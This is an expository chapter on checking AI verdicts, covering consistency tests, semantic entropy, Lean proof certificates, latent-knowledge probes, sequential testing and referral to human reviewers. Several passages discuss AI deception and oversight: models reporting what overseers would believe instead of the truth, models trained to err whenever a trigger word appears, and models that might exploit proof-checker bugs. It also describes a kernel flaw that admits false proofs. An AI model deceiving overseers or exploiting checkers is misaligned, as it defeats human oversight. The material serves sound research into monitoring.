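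A system that always answered yes would pass every test in which the verdict should stay the same. Testers should therefore also change evidence that ought to affect the verdict. In the Chinese ship case, someone could have replaced the cargo manifest with one from an ordinary grain shipment. If the chatbot had still reported nuclear components, its verdict could not have depended much on the manifest. The verdict could still have been right, since the chatbot also had signals intelligence, but officials would have known which evidence to examine.

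Passing such tests is weak evidence that the verdicts are correct, because a system can apply the same mistaken rule every time. A fraud detector that flags every payment made at night will give the same verdict however the tester rewords the question. Passing is even weaker evidence if the developer has trained the system to answer reworded questions alike, because this can make errors more uniform without making them rarer. A consistency test also uses the same system and evidence as the original verdict, so it isn't an independent measurement, and a forged manifest would produce consistent wrong answers.

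### How much do repeated answers differ in meaning?

A language model can also contradict itself when someone simply repeats the question. Counting different wordings would exaggerate the disagreement, since "yes, it is" and "that's correct" mean the same thing. Researchers therefore use a measure called semantic entropy. They ask the question several times and group the answers that imply one another, usually with the help of a second model. If p_i is the share of answers in group i, then

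Semantic entropy = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Suppose officials had asked the chatbot ten times what the ship was carrying.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All name machine tools, in ten different wordings | 0 bits |
| Seven name machine tools, two name pumps, one names medical scanners | 1.16 bits |
| Each names a different cargo | 3.32 bits |

A high figure suggests that the model is making up details that the evidence doesn't settle. But the figure can also be high when every answer is correct. If the manifest listed ten kinds of goods, for example, each answer might name a different one.

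A yes-or-no answer has only two possible meanings, so the measure adds no information beyond the share of yes answers. Asking for the facts behind the verdict is more useful, because a model that is guessing can contradict itself in more ways. A low figure is only weak evidence that the verdict is correct, because models often repeat their mistakes, as Zhang and Martinez found.

### Answers that come with a certificate

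A certificate is evidence that makes an answer easy to check, even if the answer was hard to find. If an AI system reports that 8,051 is not prime, it can supply the factors 83 and 97, and anyone can multiply them. The person checking doesn't need to trust the system or know how it found the factors. Checking certificates removes false alarms but not misses, because a number may have factors that the system didn't find.

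A formal proof is a certificate for a mathematical theorem. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use a program called Lean. The user writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step.

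Writing formal proofs used to take people years. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. Its formal proof took about 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge considers the proof far too long for any person to check. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, nevertheless confirmed it within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did it:

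1. They used the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. The export could not run any malicious code that might have been in the original files.

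Nobody had to understand the proof. People did have to understand the statement, which is much shorter.

### Does the statement mean what people think it means?

Once a program has checked the proof, most of the remaining doubt is about the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

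That mistake would be noticed quickly, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose someone excluded zero but typed a instead of b, so the code stated that aⁿ + aⁿ never equals cⁿ. This is true and has a short proof, which Lean would accept, but it covers only a tiny part of Fermat's theorem.

Checking the statement can itself be a large job. Axiom Math, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a major branch of algebra. Xena reports that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which nobody was known to have checked carefully. According to Xena, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably make the classification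 false. But the proof gives less protection against a mistake that weakens the theorem but leaves it true.

Sometimes the code doesn't contain the main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 results with code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper gives a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

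OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal checking helps, because even if the code made no difference, three papers chosen at random would all lack it about one time in six.

The public claim about a theorem can also fail to match what was proved. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. It described this result as part of a Millennium Prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the code establishes a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem accepts only if the proof also establishes further properties. Lean can't settle this, because the dispute is about what the prize requires, not whether the proof is valid.

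### A valid certificate with the wrong explanation

A certificate also doesn't show that the explanation accompanying it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this by asking a chatbot to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. Someone who knew only that the translation had passed Lean's check might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

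Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean code. This was in effect a consistency test, since the two were supposed to match, and they found contradictions. One estimate in the written proof requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the code requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, both the estimate and the method of proof differ.

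They attribute this to the way the AI system translates, which is to revise its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Therefore, no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every text.

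None of this casts doubt on the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean proof is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse an estimate from the paper still has to check that estimate.

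### Can two proof checkers make the same mistake?

A proof checker such as Lean's kernel is closer to an independent sensor than anything else in this section. It applies fixed logical rules, whereas AI models learn statistical patterns from data, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. Using several checkers written by different people also protects against a bug in one of them.

A second proof checker protects less well against someone who is looking for bugs. The release notes of Lean (2026) describe a flaw, which the developers corrected in July, that let a malicious program trick the kernel into accepting a proof of any statement, even a false one. An outside checker called nanoda did not have this flaw. But Ramana Kumar, who had discovered the flaw, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated one in nanoda. Two checkers with unrelated bugs would almost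 never accept the same faulty proof by chance, but an attacker can design a proof to fool both.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models have become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, which led some people to worry that a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen any model do this without being told to. The better remedy is a checker that has been proved unable to accept a false theorem. Breitner wrote one called con-leche, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used it on the Riemann proof. Its guarantee depends on standard set theory being consistent, which is a much smaller worry than an undiscovered bug.

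### Why "this is an attack" has no certificate

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. Mathematicians agree on most of their premises in advance, but a missile warning depends on premises about the world. In the 1983 false alarm, one of these was that the infrared signal came from rocket exhaust. A program could have correctly proved that five launches followed from that premise and the satellite readings, even though no missiles had been launched.

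The word "attack" is also hard to define formally because it involves intention. A missile launched by accident would produce the same readings as one launched on purpose.

Certificates can still help with parts of the problem. A digital signature can prove that a message came from a particular device and has not been altered since. If NORAD's computers had accepted only data with a current signature from a working sensor, they would probably have rejected the exercise tape in 1979. The Soviet satellite's readings in 1983 would have passed the same test, because the satellite did detect that light.

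### The vault and the camera

Without a certificate, the remaining option is to look inside the AI system, which may hold information that its answers leave out. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief could tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the theft. To predict that picture correctly, the system might have to represent the tampering internally, even though the picture doesn't reveal it. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report such facts.

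When an AI is trained on questions that people can answer, two quite different ways of answering fit the training data equally well.

| What happens | Answer to "Is the diamond there?" if the system reports the truth | Answer if it reports what a person watching the camera would believe |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, camera shows a false picture | No | Yes |

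If the trainers use only cases they can judge correctly, they leave out cases like the last row, and training does not favour the truthful system. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares the result to a coin toss. If the trainers include such cases without noticing the tampering, they will label them "yes" and penalise the truthful answer.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the problem, evaluated 30 proposed strategies for solving it. ARC awarded prizes totaling $70,000 to eight people, but no one had shown that the winning strategies worked.

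One idea is to keep a sensor out of training and use it only to test the system. This is meant to detect measurement tampering, which means changing a reading without changing what it is supposed to measure. For example, a scale under the diamond would expose a thief who had altered only the camera. *some hacky elk ideas* notes that the method works best when the extra sensor records a different kind of data and must be fooled in a different way. Using both infrared satellites and radar follows similar reasoning. The post also points out that tampering can produce readings identical to normal ones, as it would if the thief replaced the diamond with glass of the same weight.

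This method still requires an independent sensor, namely the extra one, but that sensor can be useful even if it is too slow or expensive for everyday decisions. For example, an organisation could inspect the cargo of 300 ships and compare the results with its AI system's verdicts. The inspections would show how the system handles forged manifests only if some of those ships carried them.

### Reading a verdict from internal activity

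A probe is a small program that tries to read an answer directly from a model's internal activity. Training one takes four steps:

1. Collect statements that people already know to be true or false.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activity at one of its layers as a long list of numbers, h.
3. Find a list of weights w and a constant b that make the formula below give results close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.
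4. Run the probe on ordinary text and set the alarm threshold so that few of these harmless cases trigger it.

Probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used probes of this type on Chinese language models. The researchers tried ten instructions at every layer and chose the best setup for each model. The best of several hundred combinations will look better than it is, so a probe chosen this way should be tested on fresh cases.

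To reproduce an earlier result on a Llama model, they set the threshold with 1,000 ordinary requests. If the target is a false-alarm rate of 1%, only about ten of those requests determine the threshold, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. It could also be quite different on medical scans or intelligence reports. Even with a rate of exactly 1%, more than nine alarms in ten will be false if the model misreports in only one case out of 1,000, as in the example at the start.

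Probes can work well when a model's output differs from the information inside it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the question. They measured the probability that a score ranks a true answer above a false one, which is 50% for guessing. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in this probability between contexts where the model was truthful and contexts where it was not. For example, if the probability were 90% in truthful contexts and 50% in untruthful ones, the probe would reach about 86%. On questions harder than those used to train it, the probe recovered 75% of the difference.

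These results are encouraging, but the researchers had caused the errors themselves, in models that could otherwise answer correctly, so there was a correct answer for the probe to find. A system that has misread the evidence may not contain one. A probe on an AI version of the Soviet warning system might have accurately shown that the system's internal activity indicated a missile. A probe can reveal a difference between what a system has inferred and what it reports, but it is not an independent sensor, because any error in the inference also affects the probe's result.

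Probes also have the problem from the vault example, because people supply the labels. A probe may learn to detect what people would believe instead of what is true, and the two match on every training case where people are right. Trainers can add common misconceptions that experts have since corrected, but this helps only if the probe also detects the truth where people are making mistakes nobody has discovered yet.

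*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) warns of a simpler failure, in which a probe trained on one or a few datasets picks up irrelevant features of those datasets. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes carried over reasonably well to other tasks with limited supervision, and the paper describes them as promising for eliciting latent knowledge. This is good evidence against the simpler failure but not against the vault's problem, because a probe that detected what people believe would also carry over to new subjects, as long as people were right about them.

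One type of probe needs no labels. Contrast-consistent search gives the model each question twice, once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and looks for a pattern of activity that makes this quantity as small as possible:

[p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + min[p(yes), p(no)]²

Here p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two answers. The squared sum penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the minimum penalises a probe that gives both answers 50%. In effect, this is a consistency test on the model's internal activity, and it has the same weakness as a consistency test on the model's answers. Any property that reverses when the answer reverses can reduce the quantity to zero. Whether the answer is true is one such property, but so is whether the person asking believes it, or whether the developer would like the model to say it.

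More ambitious ways of looking inside models have had mixed results. Researchers tried to map combinations of neurons to concepts, but lie detectors based on these maps generally did no better than simpler methods, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. In 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire reported that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. Zvi's *I Can See Everything* reports that in a preliminary audit of one model, about 90% of the neuron signals had one main function. This could make it easier to see which features of a case influenced a verdict, though finding that a neuron responds to missiles doesn't establish whether there is a missile.

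A probe is best used as a supporting check on a high-stakes verdict. If the probe contradicts the verdict, that is a reason to refer the case, but if it agrees, both may reflect the same mistake.

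## How long should checking go on before a decision?

Contradiction tests, probes and extra reviewers all take time, and in some decisions every minute of delay does harm, so an organisation needs a rule for when to stop checking. The standard rule is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The tester adds up the evidence after each check and stops when the total crosses an upper limit, which means yes, or a lower limit, which means no.

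### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a condition is present in 1 case out of 1,000. Each check takes 30 seconds and has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and the checks' errors are conditionally independent. A confirmation is four times as likely when the condition is present (80%) as when it is absent (20%), so it multiplies the odds by four. A refutation divides them by four. The odds that the condition is present are therefore

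Odds = (1/999) × 4^(confirmations − refutations)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the tester only has to track the lead, which is the number of confirmations minus the number of refutations.

| Lead | Probability that the condition is present |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.002% |
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 6.0% |
| 5 | 50.6% |
| 7 | 94.3% |
| 8 | 98.5% |
| 9 | 99.6% |

Passing 99% requires nine more yes verdicts than no verdicts. If the condition is present, this lead grows by an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per check, so reaching nine takes about 15 checks, or seven and a half minutes at 30 seconds per check.

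Most cases are harmless and end much sooner. If the tester dismisses a case when the lead falls to −3, a harmless case takes about five checks, or two and a half minutes. With these limits, the tester misses 1.6% of the real cases and raises fewer than four false alarms per million harmless ones. A plan with a fixed number of checks would need about 25 per case to match these error rates.

In *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and sequential plans for asking AI models yes-or-no questions. They proved that the best fixed plan needs four times as many answers as the best sequential plan needs on average, when each answer is only slightly informative and the required confidence is very high.

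Stopping a statistical test whenever the evidence looks good enough usually invalidates it, as it did for the audits described earlier. Wald's test avoids this problem because, in a harmless case, the probability that the evidence ever favours the condition by a factor of L is at most 1/L, however long the tester continues. A lead of nine corresponds to a factor of 4⁹, or 262,144. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses the same argument to let a reviewer stop checking a model's claims at any time.

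### Is another check worth the wait?

The 99% limit in the example does not account for losses caused by waiting. A decision-maker can include them by comparing the expected loss from deciding now with the expected loss from deciding after one more result.

Suppose a bank thinks that a payment has a 40% chance of being fraudulent. Letting a fraud through costs $1,000 and blocking an honest payment costs $250, so the cost threshold is 20%. Blocking now has an expected cost of 0.6 × $250 = $150. With one more check of the same quality as before, there are two possible results:

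- **Yes.** The bank still blocks the payment. An honest payment gets this result 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of the time, which adds 0.12 × $250 = $30 to the expected cost.
- **No.** The chance of fraud falls to 14%, so the bank lets the payment through. A fraud gets this result 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of the time, which adds 0.08 × $1,000 = $80.

The expected cost falls from $150 to $110, so the check is worth $40. The bank should run it if the check and the delay together cost less than that. In general:

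Value of a check = lowest expected cost now − average lowest expected cost after the result

A check has value only if its result could change what the bank does. After a yes, the chance of fraud is 73%. One further check is worth nothing, because a no would lower the chance only to 40%, which is still above the threshold. Two further checks are worth about $15, because two noes would lower it to 14%, which is below the threshold. An organisation that looks only one check ahead can therefore stop too early, especially when the condition is rare and no single result could justify action.

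The harm from waiting may also grow faster than the wait itself. A customer may not notice a ten-minute hold on a payment but could lose a house purchase over a two-day one. Li and colleagues allow for this and show that it makes the choice of checker more important. In one of their examples, one model is five times as informative as the other when the answer is yes, and a fifth as informative when it is no. Switching to the better-suited model as the evidence shifts reduces the harm from waiting to a third of what it would be with either model alone if harm is proportional to time, and to a thirteenth if harm grows with the square of the time.

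A simulation of this policy used the measured accuracy of 18 language models on university mathematics. At high confidence, the policy usually cost only a few per cent more than the benchmark. But the simulation drew every answer independently, even when it queried the same model again. Real models mostly repeat their mistakes, so the savings would be smaller in practice.

### What happens at the deadline?

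A hard deadline can arrive before the evidence crosses either limit. The table shows results for three deadlines, using a million cases from the first example, 1,000 of which are real.

| Deadline | Real cases confirmed | Real cases undecided | Harmless cases undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 134 | 851 | 65,500 |
| 7.5 minutes | 663 | 322 | 10,800 |
| 10 minutes | 848 | 137 | 3,500 |

With five minutes of checking, the default action for undecided cases matters more than the test. If the default is to do nothing, the organisation misses 866 of the 1,000 real cases, including 15 that it wrongly dismissed. If the default is to act, it catches the 851 undecided real cases but raises 65,500 false alarms. Acting by default is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 77 times as bad as a false alarm.

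A better default depends on the lead when time runs out. A lead of six after ten checks means a probability of 80%, which is enough to act on if the two errors are equally bad but not if a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a miss. Someone has to decide beforehand how bad each error is, because nobody can weigh them properly in the last 30 seconds. If an organisation hasn't chosen a default, its default is usually to do nothing. Petrov had no rule for how long he could think, so in practice his default was to wait.

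People can also exploit the default. If a bank releases every payment that it hasn't checked within an hour, a fraudster can flood it with suspicious payments so that some go through unchecked. If the bank blocks unchecked payments, the same flood could stop honest customers' payments. The bank could release small unchecked payments and block large ones, so that a fraudster gains little by overloading its checks.

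### When later checks repeat earlier errors

Suppose that in one harmless case out of 1,000, something misleads every check, as sunlight on clouds might mislead every reading from the same satellite. In a million cases, about 999 harmless ones would then reach a lead of nine in nine straight confirmations. Only about 984 real cases would reach it, so the probability that a confirmed case is real would be about 50% instead of 99.6%. More checks of the same kind would not help. If c is the share of harmless cases that mislead every check, then however many confirmations arrive,

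Odds ≤ prior odds / c

At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, c would have to be below about 1 in 100,000 for the probability that a yes verdict is correct to pass 99%. Few organisations could show that c is that low, so it is usually worth waiting longer for a different kind of check than for a repeat of the same one.

Panels of AI judges lose much of their evidence in this way. In the example, ten independent confirmations would raise the probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, so their confirmations would raise it only to about 11%. In one of that paper's tests, 1,000 votes gave a statistically significant result when each vote was counted as an independent observation, but not when the ten votes on each pair of answers were counted as one.

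Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applied Wald's test to debates among three AI models. After each round, an AI judge scored how far the models agreed, and the debate stopped when the scores crossed a limit or after eight rounds. On school mathematics, debates averaged 1.01 rounds and about four model calls, compared with 15 calls for a five-round debate. Accuracy was 97%, compared with 99% for the five-round debate. Because the error rate tripled, stopping this early is a poor choice for high-stakes decisions, though reasonable for homework. The test used 200 questions, which are too few to measure the increase in errors precisely.

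On multiple-choice exam questions, 99.5% of the debates ran to the eight-round limit because the judge's score did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The test used twice the resources of the fixed debate and was about as accurate. Morandi rightly treats this as a warning that if most cases run to the deadline, the checks may not be producing evidence.

Morandi also simulated scores that were correlated from one round to the next. With a correlation of 0.6, the error rates rose from under 2% to about 7%, above the 5% target. The problem is milder than in the sunlight example because this correlation fades over successive rounds, whereas a shared cause affects every round of a case.

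Verified cases can replace the assumption that scores are independent. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) monitors AI agents whose work another model scores after every step. It combines the scores so far into one measure of suspicion, records the highest level that measure reached in each of a set of runs known to have succeeded, and sets the alarm threshold above nearly all of those maximums. Because each maximum covers every step of a run, checking after each step cannot push false alarms above the chosen rate, even if the scores depend on one another. To be 95% sure that the alarm interrupts at most 5% of successful runs, the method needs at least 59 runs known to have succeeded, and new runs have to resemble them.

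### Two missiles in about a minute

On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose crew ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times (2025), drawing on the Navy investigation released in December 2025, reports that both launches happened within about a minute.

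The ship had identified the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles. Yemen's Houthi forces had attacked the ship's group with drones and missiles that night, and earlier Houthi fire had left sailors only seconds to decide (Fortune, 2024). If the jets had been missiles, they could have destroyed the ship during a long check. But the investigators found that sailors across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

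Both can be true, because much of the useful time came before the final seconds. The ship's Identification Friend or Foe system, which identifies aircraft by their automatic replies to a radio signal, had been failing for weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift, unaware of the fault, had taken over while the jets were returning, so the jets appeared as unknown contacts. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the launches so a helicopter could land, and that the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble.

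A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile when the equipment may be broken. Suppose hostile aircraft never reply and a working system gets a reply from 98% of friendly ones. Silence then multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 50. If there is an even chance that the system has failed, silence multiplies them by only about two. An operator who didn't know about the fault could therefore have treated a nearly worthless observation as strong evidence. Telling the new shift about the fault would have taken less than a minute and delayed nothing, since nobody was waiting to fire yet.

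The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Asking the carrier which of its jets were still in the air would have been a different kind of check from looking at the same screen again. Investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology and not voicing concerns, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. The crew of the Vincennes had made the opposite mistake by disregarding correct data.

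Warnings came quickly once the shooting began, but they took too long to have an effect. Around the time of the launches, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a contact labelled as a missile, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. According to Task & Purpose, investigators found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

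An order that takes five minutes can't stop a missile that is fired after one minute. A standing rule could be faster. Under this rule, any such call would suspend firing at similar contacts until the captain renewed the order. But a mistaken or hostile call during a real attack would delay the defence by some seconds, and the Navy would have to weigh that risk before deployment, as it would for any other default.

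### When should a machine decline to decide?

A machine can also stop by passing the case on. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. If R is the cost of referral and the reviewer is always right, the machine should refer a case when even its better option has an expected error cost above R:

R / C_m < p < 1 − R / C_f

In the bank example, if R is $50, the bank would let through payments with less than a 5% chance of fraud, block those with more than an 80% chance, and refer the rest. If R is more than $200, the bank should refer nothing, because no payment has an expected error cost above $200.

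Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities and a reviewer who is always right, which few are. If the reviewer can make mistakes, the bank has to use the value of the review instead. At a 40% chance of fraud, a perfect reviewer would be worth $150, but one with 80% sensitivity and specificity would be worth only $40.

Learned referral trains the machine and its referral rule together on past cases that include reviewers' decisions, so the machine can learn which cases people handle better than it does. Madras and colleagues introduced the method in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag developed it in 2020. The machine should keep a blurred scan it is uncertain about if the radiologist would only be guessing, and refer a case it is fairly confident about if a specialist would almost certainly get it right. The rule can become outdated when the machine or the reviewers change.

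### How many cases can reviewers take?

Chow's rule treats R as fixed, but R rises when reviewers are busy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the limit as an inequality:

Cases to review × time per case ≤ reviewer time available

If a proper review takes ten minutes, five reviewers working six hours each can handle 180 cases a day. If the machine refers 400, they must either leave 220 unreviewed or spend four and a half minutes on each. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that oversight is only nominal when referrals persistently exceed what reviewers can handle. Reviewers may also become less accurate before they reach that limit, so *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how their performance changes with the work they have already done and caps the number of referrals.

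Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, propose a rule that refers a case only when the expected cost of a machine error exceeds the cost of adding the case to the queue, including the delay it causes for later cases. Suppose the bank has one reviewer who needs ten minutes per payment, each review costs $40 in staff time, and each minute of waiting costs $1. If we ignore later arrivals, the rule works out as follows.

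| Payments already waiting | Cost of referral | Refer if the chance of fraud is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | 5% to 80% |
| 9 | $140 | 14% to 44% |
| 16 or more | over $200 | never |

A payment with a 60% chance of fraud should therefore go to a reviewer on a quiet morning but be blocked without review on a busy afternoon. This policy is efficient on average, but it is hard to explain to the customer and lowers the standard of checking when an attack might be filling the queue.

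The machine also has to estimate its own accuracy, and it can do so only from the cases it refers to experts. If its initial estimate is too high, it stops referring cases and gets no data to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate, which leads to more referrals at first. They tested the method on mathematics and medical exam questions, and assumed that the experts always answer correctly.

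### Which verdicts should go to a reviewer?

When capacity for checking is limited, it helps to know which verdicts are most likely to be wrong. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes a 2025 study of AI systems that look for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Five smaller models examined the same scan as the main system, and their level of agreement with it determined whether the radiologist should have more, the same or less confidence in its result. The method doesn't require access to the main system's workings. The researchers tested it on more than 2,900 scans, with one commercial and one freely available system.

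For scans with bleeding, the monitor improved relative accuracy by up to 38%, with fewer than 1% false alarms (warnings about correct results). For scans without bleeding, it produced a net gain at the rates of bleeding typical of emergency departments. At the lower rates typical of other hospital patients and outpatients, unnecessary reviews outweighed the improvement.

Suppose, for example, that the main system misses 10% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of healthy scans, and that the monitor flags half of the missed bleeds and 2% of the correctly cleared scans. In 10,000 scans with a bleed prevalence of 30%, the monitor flags 150 missed bleeds and 133 correctly cleared scans. At a prevalence of 2%, it flags 10 missed bleeds and 186 correctly cleared scans. The monitor is equally good in both settings, but each useful warning comes with about one unnecessary review at 30% prevalence and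 about 19 at 2%. A hospital should therefore set the warning threshold separately for each department.

Stanford Medicine also reports that the monitor failed to detect a wrong result in only 4% of cases. If that means 4% of all scans, and the main system erred on 10% of scans, the monitor would miss 40% of the errors. The missed errors would probably include those that all six models share.

In October 2026, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, proposed a risk score for single verdicts by panels of AI judges. It needs no correct answers and combines three warning signs:

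1. The panel as a whole doesn't clearly favour either answer.
2. Individual judges are unsure, or their verdicts differ from what the rest of the panel would predict.
3. The verdicts change when someone swaps the order of the answers or alters the grading instructions.

Each sign becomes a percentile z between 0 and 1, compared with other cases, and

Risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

The table shows how often the panel's majority was wrong on five tests, first on all items and then on the half that each method rated safest.

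| Test | All items | Safest half, new score | Safest half, best of four simpler scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

On MMLU, a set of exam questions, reviewers who checked the riskier half would see about 86% of the panel's errors. The score is therefore useful for deciding what people should check first, although simpler scores do nearly as well. It does not justify leaving the other half unchecked in a high-stakes setting, where a 6% error rate would usually be far too high. Ba and colleagues report that the score is also better than other methods at finding errors on which the panel largely agreed. But if every judge confidently makes the same mistake regardless of the order of the answers, none of the three signs would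 appear.

### Actions that buy time

Many decisions allow an intermediate action between waiting and taking the final action. An intermediate action is worthwhile if it is easy to reverse and either extends the deadline or makes the final action faster. It can therefore have a much lower threshold than the final action.

**Moving to alert** before the final decision gains time but causes more false alarms. In the opening example, suppose a commander orders an alert at a lead of five, when the probability that the condition is real is about 50%, and acts only at a lead of nine. If the condition is real, the alert comes after about four minutes, more than three minutes before the final limit. In a million cases there would be about 984 justified alerts and 960 false ones, compared with fewer than four false alarms at the final limit. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a false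 alert does. Crews tire and may stop taking alerts seriously. In a nuclear crisis, the other side may also see the preparations and begin its own, so the alert could make the feared attack more likely. A quiet step, such as calling senior officers to the telephone, avoids most of that risk but gains less time.

Holding a payment keeps both options open for the bank, but the customer bears part of the cost. If the total cost of a hold is $5 an hour, the check described earlier, which is worth $40, justifies waiting up to eight hours. The bank must also decide beforehand what happens when the hold expires, because otherwise it will still have no default at that point.

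Repeating a measurement helps most when the first error was random, such as a patient moving during a scan, and helps little when the cause is still present. In 1983, a second reading from the same satellite a minute later would probably have shown the same sunlight, while a reading after the sun had moved might not have. A repeat CT scan also exposes the patient to more radiation and delays treatment, so a different test may be better even if it takes longer.

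## When can an automated verdict be trusted over a human's?

Referring a case to a person makes sense only if that person is more likely than the machine to get it right. Researchers have compared people with machines or simple formulas for more than 70 years, and people have seldom done clearly better. But these comparisons require known correct answers, which are unavailable for many high-stakes decisions. Machines can also fail in a way that individual experts can't, as two governments discovered after they let computers decide benefit cases.

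### Experts and formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about a person. An expert can weigh the facts and form a judgement, or a clerk can enter them in a formula based on how past cases turned out. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a trainee would pass a course. In all but one, the formula was more accurate than the experts or about as accurate.

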